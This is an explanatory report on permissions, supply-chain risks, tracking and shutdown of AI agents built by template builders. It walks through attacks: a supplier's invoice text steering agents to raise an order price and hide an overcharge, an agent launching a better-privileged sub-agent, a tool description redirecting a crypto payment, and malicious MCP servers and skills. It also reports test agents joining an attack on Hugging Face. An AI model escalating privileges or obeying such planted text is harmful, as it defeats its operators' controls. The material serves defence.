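In the rule P ⊆ C ∩ L ∩ T, P is the set of permissions the new agent receives, C is the set its creator holds, L is the set policy allows, and T is the set the task needs. The rule means that every permission in P must also be in C, L and T.

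Suppose a builder creates the invoice agent from a template that grants read, edit and email permissions. The task only requires the agent to read and to email reports to one address.

| Permission | Template grants | Creator holds | Policy allows | Task needs | New agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices and orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edit orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
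| Email the report address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Email other staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Email outside addresses | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The formula omits the template because the permissions in a template are only proposed. Policy alone would block email to outside addresses but still let the agent edit orders. Only the task limit removes that permission. The creator limit makes no difference in this table, but without it an agent could gain access by creating another agent with more rights than its own.

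Sometimes a task needs more access than the new agent's creator has or policy allows. For example, if some invoices cite archived orders that the creator's account can't open, the new agent can't open those orders either. It has to leave those invoices to a clerk until someone with the authority widens its access.

Software can look up C and L in the company's records, but somebody has to estimate T. Models estimate it poorly, and in the ClawArena-Team tests the typical sub-agent could open at least twice as many files as it used. A practical method is to start with no permissions and add them as tests fail, since a missing permission causes an error, unlike a surplus one.

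An agent's task can also change while its tools stay the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that finishes editing and testing code and starts deploying it. Its actions now have larger consequences, although nobody has changed any part of the agent. Permissions that suited testing may be too broad for deployment.

Many agents have not followed the rule. In March 2025, *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* reported that agents could by default call any tool at any time and had full access to all their data. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) describes programs such as OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. These programs have all the privileges of the user who starts them. In the notation above, P equals C whatever the task. Every component inside such a program has the same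 privileges, so a fault in one can affect anything the user can reach.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a design that separates a component from its permissions. An agent can activate a skill, which is a package of instructions and tools, but this does not give it the file, command-line or MCP access that the tools require. The agent must already have that access or get it separately. An invoice agent could therefore load a skill for editing orders but be unable to use it without the required access.

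### The confused deputy problem

Limiting an agent's own permissions does not limit what it can get other agents to do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes the confused deputy problem. An agent that lacks permission for an action asks another agent that has permission to take it, and the other agent accepts the request as a legitimate instruction.

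Suppose the invoice agent cannot edit orders, but the purchasing department's agent can. A supplier writes on an invoice that the price has changed and that order 4471 needs updating. The invoice agent passes this on as a request, and the purchasing agent raises the price on the order from €11.90 to €12.40. The invoice now matches the order, so the €20 overcharge no longer shows up. The database accepts the change because it comes from an account that may edit orders, and neither agent has exceeded its permissions.

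Reid and colleagues point out that other kinds of process have the same weakness, but think language models are particularly prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a prompt. They base this argument on how models work and do not measure how often the problem occurs.

In one variant, the agent without permission configures and launches a new agent that has it. Suppose the invoice agent can't email suppliers, but it can ask the company's builder to create sub-agents, and the builder's account can email anyone. The invoice agent writes a definition that includes an email tool, and the builder launches it. If the company's software treats the builder as the creator, the email tool lies within C and the launch appears to follow the rule. The rule works only if C is the requesting agent's access. A company that doesn't need sub-agents can prevent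 this variant by not letting agents create them.

Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing authority at each delegation, so that no agent can pass on more permissions than it holds. If agent 0 creates agent 1, which creates agent 2, their permission sets should satisfy P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀. They also recommend checking authority again at every privileged action, because a delay, retry or handoff can make an earlier check out of date. If someone withdraws a permission during a long task, the agents using it should have to stop.

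Before editing order 4471, the purchasing agent's software would check whether the accounts department is allowed to change prices. It isn't allowed to, so the edit would fail even if the model had accepted the request.

If applied too strictly, this check would also prevent useful delegation, since an agent often asks another for help because it lacks the other's access. To avoid this, the company can let the invoice agent request a price change but not make one. The purchasing agent would then edit the order only after a buyer had confirmed the new price.

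### The privilege ratchet

In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) survey agents that change their own models, memory, tools or design without a person approving each step. They argue that if the first agent has too much access, all its descendants inherit it, and later changes add to that access but rarely reduce it. They call this the privilege ratchet.

If each generation copies its parent's permissions and adds a set A of its own, generation k has

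Pₖ = P₀ ∪ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₖ

where ∪ combines sets. Nothing in this formula removes a permission, so an unneeded right to edit orders in P₀ is still there after twenty generations. Under the inheritance rule, software works out each generation's permissions afresh from its task, and the right to edit drops out the first time.

Lin and colleagues also describe a bias in automatic selection against tools that check inputs or permissions. These checks slow an agent down, so a process that rewards speed and success tends to discard such tools and keep ones that can do more. Inherited tools can also become dangerous in combination. An agent that inherits one tool for reading files and another for sending email can leak documents, even if neither parent could.

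There is little evidence for the ratchet. Lin and colleagues define it but do not measure permissions over successive generations. They also contradict themselves by writing that the highest possible risk is effectively fixed at the start and "can only increase thereafter". It would be more defensible to say that the initial access sets a minimum, but even that fails if someone removes permissions.

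Their case study tested Hermes, an open-source framework whose agents evolve by themselves. All 40 attempted attacks persisted, and the built-in scanner blocked only one. The paper's abstract does not explain how a blocked attack could also persist. At most, the test shows that malicious content can survive in one framework, not that excess permissions build up.

They also cite earlier tests in which agents created or reused vulnerable tools in over 76 per cent of cases and failed to reject malicious outside tools in about 93 per cent. The first figure comes from agents built on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, so newer models may do better.

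*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* argues that a broad permission passes silently to later versions of an agent, which may behave differently from the one a person approved. The paper presents its claims about the direction of this change as its own inference. It also argues that narrow, fixed permissions eventually stop a changing agent from doing useful work or bring back constant requests for approval. It therefore rejects both fixed permissions and permissions that the agent can adjust for itself.

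A company could let software reduce an agent's access automatically but require a person to approve any increase. If the invoice agent went 60 days without editing an order, the software could withdraw its right to do so. The company would need exceptions for rare jobs, such as a year-end check.

### One flaw in many agents

Suppose a new invoice prompt has a 5 per cent chance of containing a serious flaw. If twelve subsidiaries each write their own, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one prompt is flawed is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent. The chance that all twelve are flawed is practically zero. If the subsidiaries share one template, the chance of a flaw is 5 per cent, but a flaw would affect all twelve agents.

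The expected number of flawed agents is 0.6 whether or not the agents share a template. Sharing a template makes a flaw less likely but more damaging, and it lets the company devote the time needed for twelve reviews to reviewing one template.

A connector can spread a flaw further than a template can, because agents built from different templates may use the same connector. Subsidiaries that copied the invoice template still call the same purchasing server, so a fault in that server can reach all their agents on the same day.

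A malicious component can also use whatever access the agent has. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, OpenClaw does not isolate skills from the agent's authority, so a malicious skill, once installed, has complete control over the agent's identity. An unneeded permission to edit orders may therefore do no harm for a year, until someone adds a malicious component that uses it.

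### The postmark-mcp package

Companies use the Postmark service to send email from their software. In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported that `postmark-mcp`, a package on the public JavaScript registry npm, was stealing email. Koi described it as the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

The package's developer had copied Postmark's code and published it under the same name. It worked as described for 15 versions, and people recommended it to colleagues. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line that secretly sent a copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Koi says that nothing else changed, and an agent using the tool would still have received the usual confirmation that its email had been sent.

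If the invoice agent had sent its reports through this package, a stranger would have received them all. If Koi is right that only the one line differed, neither the definition's version number nor a saved copy of the tool descriptions would have revealed the change.

Koi acknowledges that its estimate of the leak's scale is partly guesswork. It started with 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20 per cent were in active use and counted each of those as a separate organisation, which gave 300 organisations. If each leaked 10 to 50 emails a day, the total would have been 3,000 to 15,000 emails daily.

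Paubox reports only 1,643 total downloads before the package disappeared from npm. One organisation can download a package many times, and some downloads may have been of earlier, harmless versions. The number of organisations affected could be far below 300, but neither count is enough to determine it.

Koi contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package. This prevented new downloads but did not remove copies already installed. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, recorded the malicious code on 26 September. Postmark said that it was not involved, that it had not published its own MCP server on npm and that its services were unaffected. It told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider changing any passwords they had sent by email.

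The company could have prevented the leak by setting the mail service to block email from that account to any address except the report address. Instructing the agent to email only that address would not have worked, because the package added the hidden recipient after the agent made its call.

### Malicious skills in OpenClaw's registry

OpenClaw users can extend their agents with skills from ClawHub, a public registry. Antiy's *ClawHavoc* reports that on 1 February 2026 Koi discovered a large, coordinated upload of malicious skills there. Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills in the registry and found that 341, or about 12 per cent, were malicious. It attributed 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign.

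The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video summarisers and connections to Google's office software, among other things. Users were usually told that they first had to install another program, which stole passwords and other private data.

By 16 February, the registry had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi had found 824 malicious ones. The number of malicious skills found had more than doubled, but their share of the registry had fallen to just under 8 per cent. According to Unit 42, another firm, Bitdefender, classed about 17 per cent of the skills it analysed as malicious. Koi and Bitdefender may have examined different skills at different times.

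These figures don't show how many victims the skills had. One popular malicious skill could do more damage than 300 that nobody installed. Koi and Bitdefender sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in drawing attention to the problem, although Koi published the names of the skills it found.

Koi gave ClawHub its list of skills so that the registry could remove them. OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-detection service, would scan every published skill. Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* dates the announcement to 7 February.

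1. Software packages the skill and checks whether VirusTotal already has an analysis of it.
2. If not, a language model examines the skill's instructions and code for behaviour such as downloading outside programs or reading sensitive data.
3. The registry automatically approves a skill that the model judges harmless, and blocks one that it judges malicious. A suspicious skill stays available with a warning.
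4. The service scans every active skill again each day.

This is approval by policy, applied to a component instead of a whole agent. OpenClaw warns that a clean result does not mean a skill is safe. A skill can contain harmful instructions in ordinary language, which may not resemble any known malware.

The risk is greater when an automated builder chooses the components. If the model selects skills by their descriptions, it relies on text the attacker wrote, whereas a person might wonder why a video summariser needs a separate program.

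### Pinning versions and vetting catalogues

Version pinning keeps an agent on one exact version of a component. An agent pinned to version 1.0.15 of `postmark-mcp` would not have leaked any email through it, while one set to use the latest version would have started leaking as soon as it updated.

Pinning works best with a waiting period. OSV recorded the malicious version nine days after its release, so a company that waited 14 days before adopting new versions would have had time to learn of the problem. But waiting also delays security fixes, so the company needs a way to adopt urgent ones sooner.

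Pinning doesn't protect against a skill that was malicious from its first version, because the agent would keep using the malicious code. It also can't prevent changes to the code on a server that another company runs.

A vetted catalogue limits a builder to components that someone has checked. This could have kept `postmark-mcp` out, because a reviewer who looked for it in Postmark's official documentation would not have found it. But a reviewer who checked only the code would have approved each of the first 15 versions. The catalogue should therefore list specific approved versions, so that approving one does not admit later ones.

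Reviewing each component is manageable for a company that uses a few dozen connectors but much harder for a public registry. ClawHub grew by over 7,800 skills in about 15 days, or more than 500 a day. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take over 80 hours a day, which explains why OpenClaw relies on scans.

### Permission manifests and AgentBound

A permission manifest lists what a component may access, much as an Android app declares that it needs the camera. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes and enforces manifests for MCP servers. The manifests use a fixed list of capabilities, such as reading files, running commands and connecting to the internet.

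1. A small model, GPT-5 mini, reads a server's code and documentation. It drafts a manifest with a reason for each capability.
2. It does this five times, because its drafts vary.
3. A larger model, GPT-5, compares the drafts, consults the code and writes the final manifest.
4. The server's developer reviews the result. Ordinary software has already rejected duplicates and any capability outside the fixed list.
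5. When the server starts, the user narrows the general capabilities, for example from reading files to reading one folder.
6. AgentBound runs the server in a container and blocks everything else.

Bühler and colleagues generated manifests for 296 popular servers, once with their own list of capabilities and once with Android's. This cost $99.25 in total, or about 17 cents per manifest.

The reported accuracy of 80.9 per cent is based on few answers. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers, and 74 per cent did not reply. The published percentages correspond to 17 acceptances, four rejections and four discussions still open. The accuracy figure is 17 ÷ 21, which excludes the open discussions. With a sample this small, the true rate could be between about 60 and 92 per cent. The developers who replied may also differ from those who did not.

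As a closer check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests matched theirs on 787 of 816 entries (96.4 per cent), but only 28 of the 48 manifests matched completely. Much of the agreement came from correctly leaving out capabilities such as camera access, since a typical server needs only a few of the 17 capabilities the researchers counted.

Of the 29 differences, 23 were capabilities missing from the generated manifest and six were extra ones. A missing capability is usually safer than an extra one, because the server fails and someone notices. Extra access can go unnoticed, although one developer pointed out that a manifest allowed file reading when the server only called web services. None of the developers who replied reported a missing capability, which suggests that some approved the manifests without checking them closely.

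Enforcement added about 0.1 to 0.4 seconds to a server's startup, excluding the time to download and install it. After that, a typical operation took less than a millisecond longer, which would not noticeably slow an agent that spends 30 seconds on an invoice.

The researchers also ran malicious servers inside AgentBound.

| What the server tried to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Read a private login key and send it away | Blocked |
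| Connect to an address outside its permitted list | Blocked |
| Use files or commands outside its permissions | Blocked |
| Persuade the agent to redirect a payment made through another server | Not blocked |
| Exploit a flaw in how the server queries its own database | Not blocked |

AgentBound stopped all the attacks by eight of 14 servers from public test collections, some of the attacks by one, and none by the other five. The attacks that succeeded used only permitted access or targeted the model. In one attack, the description of a server for telling the time contained an instruction to send cryptocurrency to the wrong place, and the agent made the transfer through another server that was working normally.

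AgentBound would probably not have stopped `postmark-mcp` either. The package had to contact Postmark to send any email, and the hidden copy could travel in the same permitted request. AgentBound also could not have contained the main ClawHub campaign if users installed the extra program themselves, outside the container.

Bühler and colleagues also started their security tests from sound manifests. For four servers, they generated the manifests from the original, harmless code, and they wrote the others by hand. A model that generated a manifest from the malicious code might list the malicious behaviour as something the server needs. A manifest records what a component uses, which can be more than the task requires.

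A builder should therefore treat a manifest as a request and compare it with the company's policy and the task. If one connector can send the invoice reports with access only to the mail service, and another also requests access to files, the builder should choose the first. Software can also compare each new version's manifest with the previous one and hold any update that requests more access. This works only for servers the company runs itself. If another company hosts the purchasing server, the buyer can't put it in a container and has to limit the account the agent uses there instead.

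## Tracking, stopping and answering for deployed agents

When a company learns that an email connector is leaking messages, it has to find every agent that uses the connector, including agents that nobody reviewed. Suppose a clerk described an invoice agent to an agent builder, which launched it the same day without review. To oversee this agent, the company needs a record of its existence, its owner and what it can reach, and a registry can supply the first two and part of the last. The company also needs to know what the agent has done. Giving the agent its own identity links its access and actions to it, and activity logs record those actions.

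### Finding the agent in a registry

An agent registry is an inventory of an organisation's agents, with their owners, permissions and status. Microsoft's registry is part of Agent 365, its product for managing agents, which became generally available on 1 May 2026. According to *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026), a record can include the agent's publisher, platform, owner, permissions, tools and recent use. A map also shows which agents connect to each other. For Copilot Studio agents, Microsoft lists the connectors each one uses, so an administrator could check the records for a leaking connector.

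Pozin and Baroudi, who write for Microsoft, acknowledge in a footnote that the registry lacks some fields for some agents, although they say it eliminates blind spots. Other agents may not appear at all. Microsoft includes unfinished drafts only from Copilot Studio. Agents hosted by Amazon or Google appear after an administrator connects those platforms, a feature that was still in preview in May. Agents that employees run on their own computers require another preview feature, which at first detected only OpenClaw on Windows. If the clerk used a builder that none of these features covers, the company would have to find the agent another way, perhaps by noticing an unfamiliar account on the purchasing server.

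On 9 April, Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2026), released a preview of a registry that lists agents, tools, skills and MCP servers. The registry is intended to help teams find and reuse what colleagues have built.

| | Microsoft, for Copilot Studio agents | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| How an agent enters | Software adds it as soon as someone creates it | Its creator submits a record, which software can fill in from the agent's live address |
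| What approval decides | Policy has already approved the agent, so it is active at once | Whether colleagues can find the record |
| What happens after a change | Software updates the record | The record goes back to draft and needs approval again |

According to AWS, a curator approves or rejects each record in its registry unless the administrator has turned on automatic approval. This decision applies to the catalogue, so an agent with a rejected record might still work for anyone who knows its address. Curators also deprecate records that are no longer in use, but this might not stop the agent. The later documentation in AWS's *agent-registry-control* mentions automatic detection of resources, which could help find agents whose creators never submitted them.

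A tester reported in InfoQ (2026) that changed records go back to draft. This rule gives a curator a chance to notice a new payment tool, but makes more work for teams that update their agents often. The tester also found that one of three searches in Japanese returned nothing until the records had descriptions in both languages. A company with subsidiaries in several countries could therefore fail to find an agent it has on record.

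### A separate identity for each agent

If the clerk's agent signs in with the clerk's own account, the purchasing database records the agent's actions under the clerk's name, and the company can't disable the account without locking the clerk out. Entra Agent ID, part of Microsoft's sign-in system, gives an agent its own account, called an agent identity. Each identity is created from a parent record called a blueprint and can inherit its permissions. The company could make one blueprint for invoice agents and a separate identity for each of its twelve subsidiaries. An administrator could then look up one agent's owners, permissions and sign-ins, and disable that agent without affecting the other eleven.

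Some agents don't have their own identity. Microsoft says unpublished agents in the same project on Foundry, its developer platform, share one, so sign-in records can't show which of them opened a file. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* says agents made with earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Foundry may have ordinary application accounts instead of agent identities. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page of machine-written summaries of changes to Microsoft's documentation, reports that Microsoft began moving older Copilot Studio agents to agent identities automatically in September 2026.

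An agent can also act on behalf of a signed-in employee, using the employee's identity and permissions, according to Microsoft. A list of the agent's own permissions would therefore be incomplete. It would also omit a key that the purchasing server accepts outside Microsoft's system.

### Reconstructing what the agent did

If a supplier complains that the Friday agent wrongly reported an overcharge, an investigator has to combine several logs, because no single log is likely to record everything that happened.

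1. The registry record identifies the agent, its owner and the platform it runs on.
2. The sign-in log shows when the agent connected and to which system.
3. The audit log shows who created the agent and who changed its permissions.
4. The log of the run, if the hosting service keeps one, shows the tool calls and their results.
5. The purchasing database's own log confirms which orders the agent opened.

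Investigators can filter Microsoft's sign-in log for agents, but Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether its audit logs identify them. According to Microsoft's FAQ, audit logs don't distinguish agents by default. An agent's actions appear as those of an application or a user, and the investigator has to look up the account to find out whether it belongs to an agent. Microsoft's instructions for disabling agents, however, describe an `agentType` field that identifies them. A company should check which description fits its own logs before it has an incident to investigate.

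Logs also have to be kept long enough to investigate late complaints. According to Microsoft, administrators can view warnings about risky agents for up to 90 days, which would be too short a period if the supplier complained after six months. Deleting a Copilot Studio agent removes its registry record and identity, but Microsoft keeps the activity data.

Software can monitor some of these logs. Microsoft's software checks for six types of unusual behaviour, including spikes in sign-ins and access to unfamiliar resources. It might flag an agent that sends every supplier's bank details to a stranger, but probably not one that opens the usual orders and misreads the prices, because that agent's sign-ins would look normal.

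### Stopping an agent

"Switching off" an agent can mean several things, and each can leave something running.

| Step | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Block new use | Employees starting the agent | Runs already under way, and use through channels the block doesn't cover |
| End running sessions | The loops working at that moment | New runs, and tasks already handed to another company's agent |
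| Revoke credentials | Access that depends on those credentials | Temporary access already issued, and systems that accept a different key |
| Stop the sub-agents | Work the agent handed out | Sub-agents that nobody recorded |
| Reassign the agent | The previous owner's control | The agent, exactly as before |
| Delete the agent | Further use of the agent | Copies of it, and accounts that the deletion didn't remove |

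An agent may keep its access for a while after an administrator disables its identity. It can't get new access tokens, the temporary passes that let it use other systems, but it may already hold valid ones. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) says that access tokens expire in 60 or 90 minutes. At 30 seconds per invoice, eight sub-agents could process between 960 and 1,440 more invoices in that time.

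Some Microsoft services, such as Exchange Online, cut off access sooner through a feature called continuous access evaluation. They react almost at once when an administrator disables an account, if the token supports the feature. Office 365 for IT Pros discusses application accounts, and agent identities may behave differently. The company can measure the delay by disabling a test agent during a run and recording the time of its last successful tool call.

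To stop all agents at once, an administrator can use three of Microsoft's access policies. One blocks agent identities, another blocks the separate user accounts that some agents have, and a third stops employees from signing in to agents. Blocking agent identities alone would not stop an agent that works through an employee's account, so Microsoft recommends using all three to temporarily block agents across an organisation. New agent identities can still be created under these policies, but they can't sign in.

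Microsoft also recommends running the policies in report-only mode first, which records what they would have blocked without blocking it. The company won't have time for this during an incident, so it should run the test well beforehand. A general block can also break Microsoft's own products, and Microsoft warns that it may lead teams to use ordinary application accounts, which are harder to track as agents.

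An administrator can mark an agent as compromised, which raises its risk level to high. This blocks the agent only if the company has already set a policy to block high-risk agents. Otherwise, the administrator still has to disable it.

How to stop sub-agents depends on how they sign in. If the eight invoice sub-agents run inside the main agent's software and use its identity, they lose access when the main agent does. If they have their own identities from one blueprint, disabling the blueprint blocks them all and prevents new ones. It also stops the other subsidiaries' agents if they came from the same blueprint. According to Entra Diff, disabling a blueprint in all the organisations that use it can also make their agents fail. None of these steps stops a sub-agent created on another platform, so the main agent's software should record the identity and location of every agent it creates.

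Large groups of agents are a practical concern. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. These were test agents, not products of a template builder.

The best order of steps depends on the fault. For the leaking connector, the company should revoke the mail credential first, because this cuts off every agent that shares it, including ones missing from the registry. It can then end the sessions and block new ones. If the fault is only a badly worded report, the company could block new runs and let the current ones finish. After an abrupt stop, someone has to check for unfinished invoices. If an attacker got in, Microsoft advises replacing the agent's credentials before switching it back on.

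Deletion should usually come last, because it can destroy evidence. An administrator who deletes an agent made in Microsoft's Agent Builder also deletes its files. Microsoft says the agent may remain on employees' lists for up to 24 hours, although they can no longer use it. In Entra, deleting an agent identity leaves behind any user account the agent had. That account can't sign in, but according to Microsoft it does not appear as disabled or deleted, and an administrator has to remove it by hand.

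### Agents whose owner has left

If the clerk who built the Friday agent resigns, the agent can keep checking invoices with nobody to correct it. Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent between an owner, who manages its settings and credentials, and a sponsor, who decides whether the company still needs it. Microsoft requires a sponsor for each agent identity but not an owner, so an agent can have someone accountable for it but nobody responsible for its day-to-day technical management.

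Software that creates the identity without a signed-in user must also name at least one person or group as the sponsor. The person named may never have seen the agent, so a company that launches agents automatically should also have the sponsor confirm the role.

Sponsors can stop an agent but not restart it. In September 2026, Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) recorded a correction to Microsoft's documentation, which had said that sponsors could do both. If the sponsor of an ownerless agent disables it by mistake, an administrator has to restore it.

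When a sponsor leaves, Entra transfers the role to that person's manager. Someone is still responsible for the agent, but the manager may not know that it exists or that one supplier always bills in two parts. Naming a group as sponsor reduces the harm from one departure, although each member may assume that another is watching the agent. Technical ownership must be handled separately. Microsoft lets administrators give some agents a new owner, who gets full editing rights and the previous owner's uploaded files. Pozin and Baroudi also describe a rule that automatically reassigns ownerless agents, starting with those made in Agent Builder.

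Access that expires is safer because it ends even if no one remembers the agent. A company can grant permissions in a package with an end date, and Entra notifies the sponsor as the date approaches. Microsoft says the agent loses that access if the sponsor does nothing. Permissions the agent received in other ways, such as those inherited from its blueprint, may remain.

A company can also remove inactive agents. Entra Diff summarises a preview policy that notifies owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. The policy would catch an abandoned experiment but miss the Friday agent, because new invoices keep it active. It would also disable an agent needed only for a year-end check. Regularly asking sponsors whether they still need an agent would handle both cases, if they read the question before answering.

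### Surveys of approval, tracing and control

Several surveys suggest that many organisations lack these controls, though most of the sponsors sell products that provide them. The risk management software company Optro found that 45 per cent of respondents knew or suspected that agents were often deployed "without formal approval or review", according to IT Brew's *AI agents continue to drive tech industry*. The article does not give the sample size or the full question. Optro (2026) surveyed over 800 people for a report published in March, but it is unclear whether the 45 per cent comes from that survey. The figure also combines respondents who knew of such deployments with those who only suspected them, and it does not measure the share of agents deployed without approval.

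Salt Labs, the research arm of the security company Salt Security, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. Only 12.5 per cent said they could consistently trace the full path of all their agents, from the first instruction through the tools used to the outcome, and only 17.5 per cent said they could automatically stop an agent that began behaving unexpectedly. Nothing indicates that the sample was random; if it was, the margins of error would be between 3 and 4 points.

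These questions set a high standard, since a company that can trace only nine of its ten agents would not count among the 12.5 per cent. Most companies without an automatic stop said they could intervene by hand or take the whole application offline. That may be enough for an invoice agent with one clerk watching it, but it would be slow for hundreds of agents working overnight.

Salt Security's *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026) reports that 15.7 per cent of respondents said they could determine everything a particular agent did the previous day within minutes, while 64.5 per cent said they would need hours or days. Salt also claims on the same page that half of organisations have had an AI do something unauthorised, but the underlying figure, 49.8 per cent, includes respondents who only suspected this and actions that were just unexpected. Salt sells software for detecting and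 responding to such behaviour.

Independent figures are hard to find. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, reported in April 2026 that only 15 per cent of respondents had defined owners for more than three-quarters of their agents. More than half reported between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents. The Alliance discloses that Strata, an identity software company, paid for another of its surveys, which had 285 responses, and helped to write the questions. Deloitte found that about 80 per cent of organisations lacked mature controls such as monitoring and audit trails, but it sells advice on such matters.

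The surveys' findings agree with each other, but they also suit the surveys' sponsors. The surveys are reasonable evidence that weak tracing and unclear ownership are common, but poor evidence of the exact share of companies affected. A company can get a more useful figure by choosing ten of its own agents at random and timing how long staff take to name each agent's owner, list what it did yesterday and stop a test copy of it.

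### Legal responsibility for an unreviewed agent

A sponsor answers for an agent inside the company, but the law generally places duties on the companies that make and use it. The European Union's AI Act calls them providers and deployers, and its strictest rules cover "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or judging a person's creditworthiness. An agent that only compares invoices with orders would probably not be high-risk, but an agent made with the same builder to rank job applicants probably would be.

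The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It covers agents specifically, whatever their level of risk, but is voluntary for companies.

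| | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Builder vendor | Must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical help it needs | Should settle its share of responsibility with the deploying organisation |
| Deploying organisation | Must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months | Should limit the agent's tools and data, name responsible people, test and monitor the agent, and train its users |
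| Before launch | The provider must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements | The organisation should assess the risks and test the agent |
| During use | People must be able to override or stop the system | People should approve important actions at set checkpoints |

Under the Act, a vendor that sells a recruitment agent under its own name would be its provider. But a company that turns a general-purpose builder into a recruitment tool can unexpectedly become the provider itself and take on heavier duties. It would then have to design the agent for human oversight, document it and assess it before use, even if a clerk created it from a one-sentence description.

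Neither text requires a named person to approve every agent before launch. The Act comes closer, because a high-risk system can't lawfully go live without the assessment. For most listed uses, the provider does this assessment itself, and no regulator has to approve the result. Some deployers, including public bodies, must also assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before first use. A substantial change to a system can require a new assessment, so a company that generates new versions automatically would need to detect such changes. Singapore's checkpoints mainly cover actions by a running agent, such as an irreversible payment, and the organisation decides how to authorise the launch.

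The two texts also don't settle who covers the loss if the Friday agent wrongly accuses a supplier and the company withholds payment. That depends on the contracts and general liability law. The supplier will normally claim against the company it billed, which may then try to recover the loss from the builder's vendor. That would be difficult without records showing whether the mistake came from the builder, a connector or the clerk's description.
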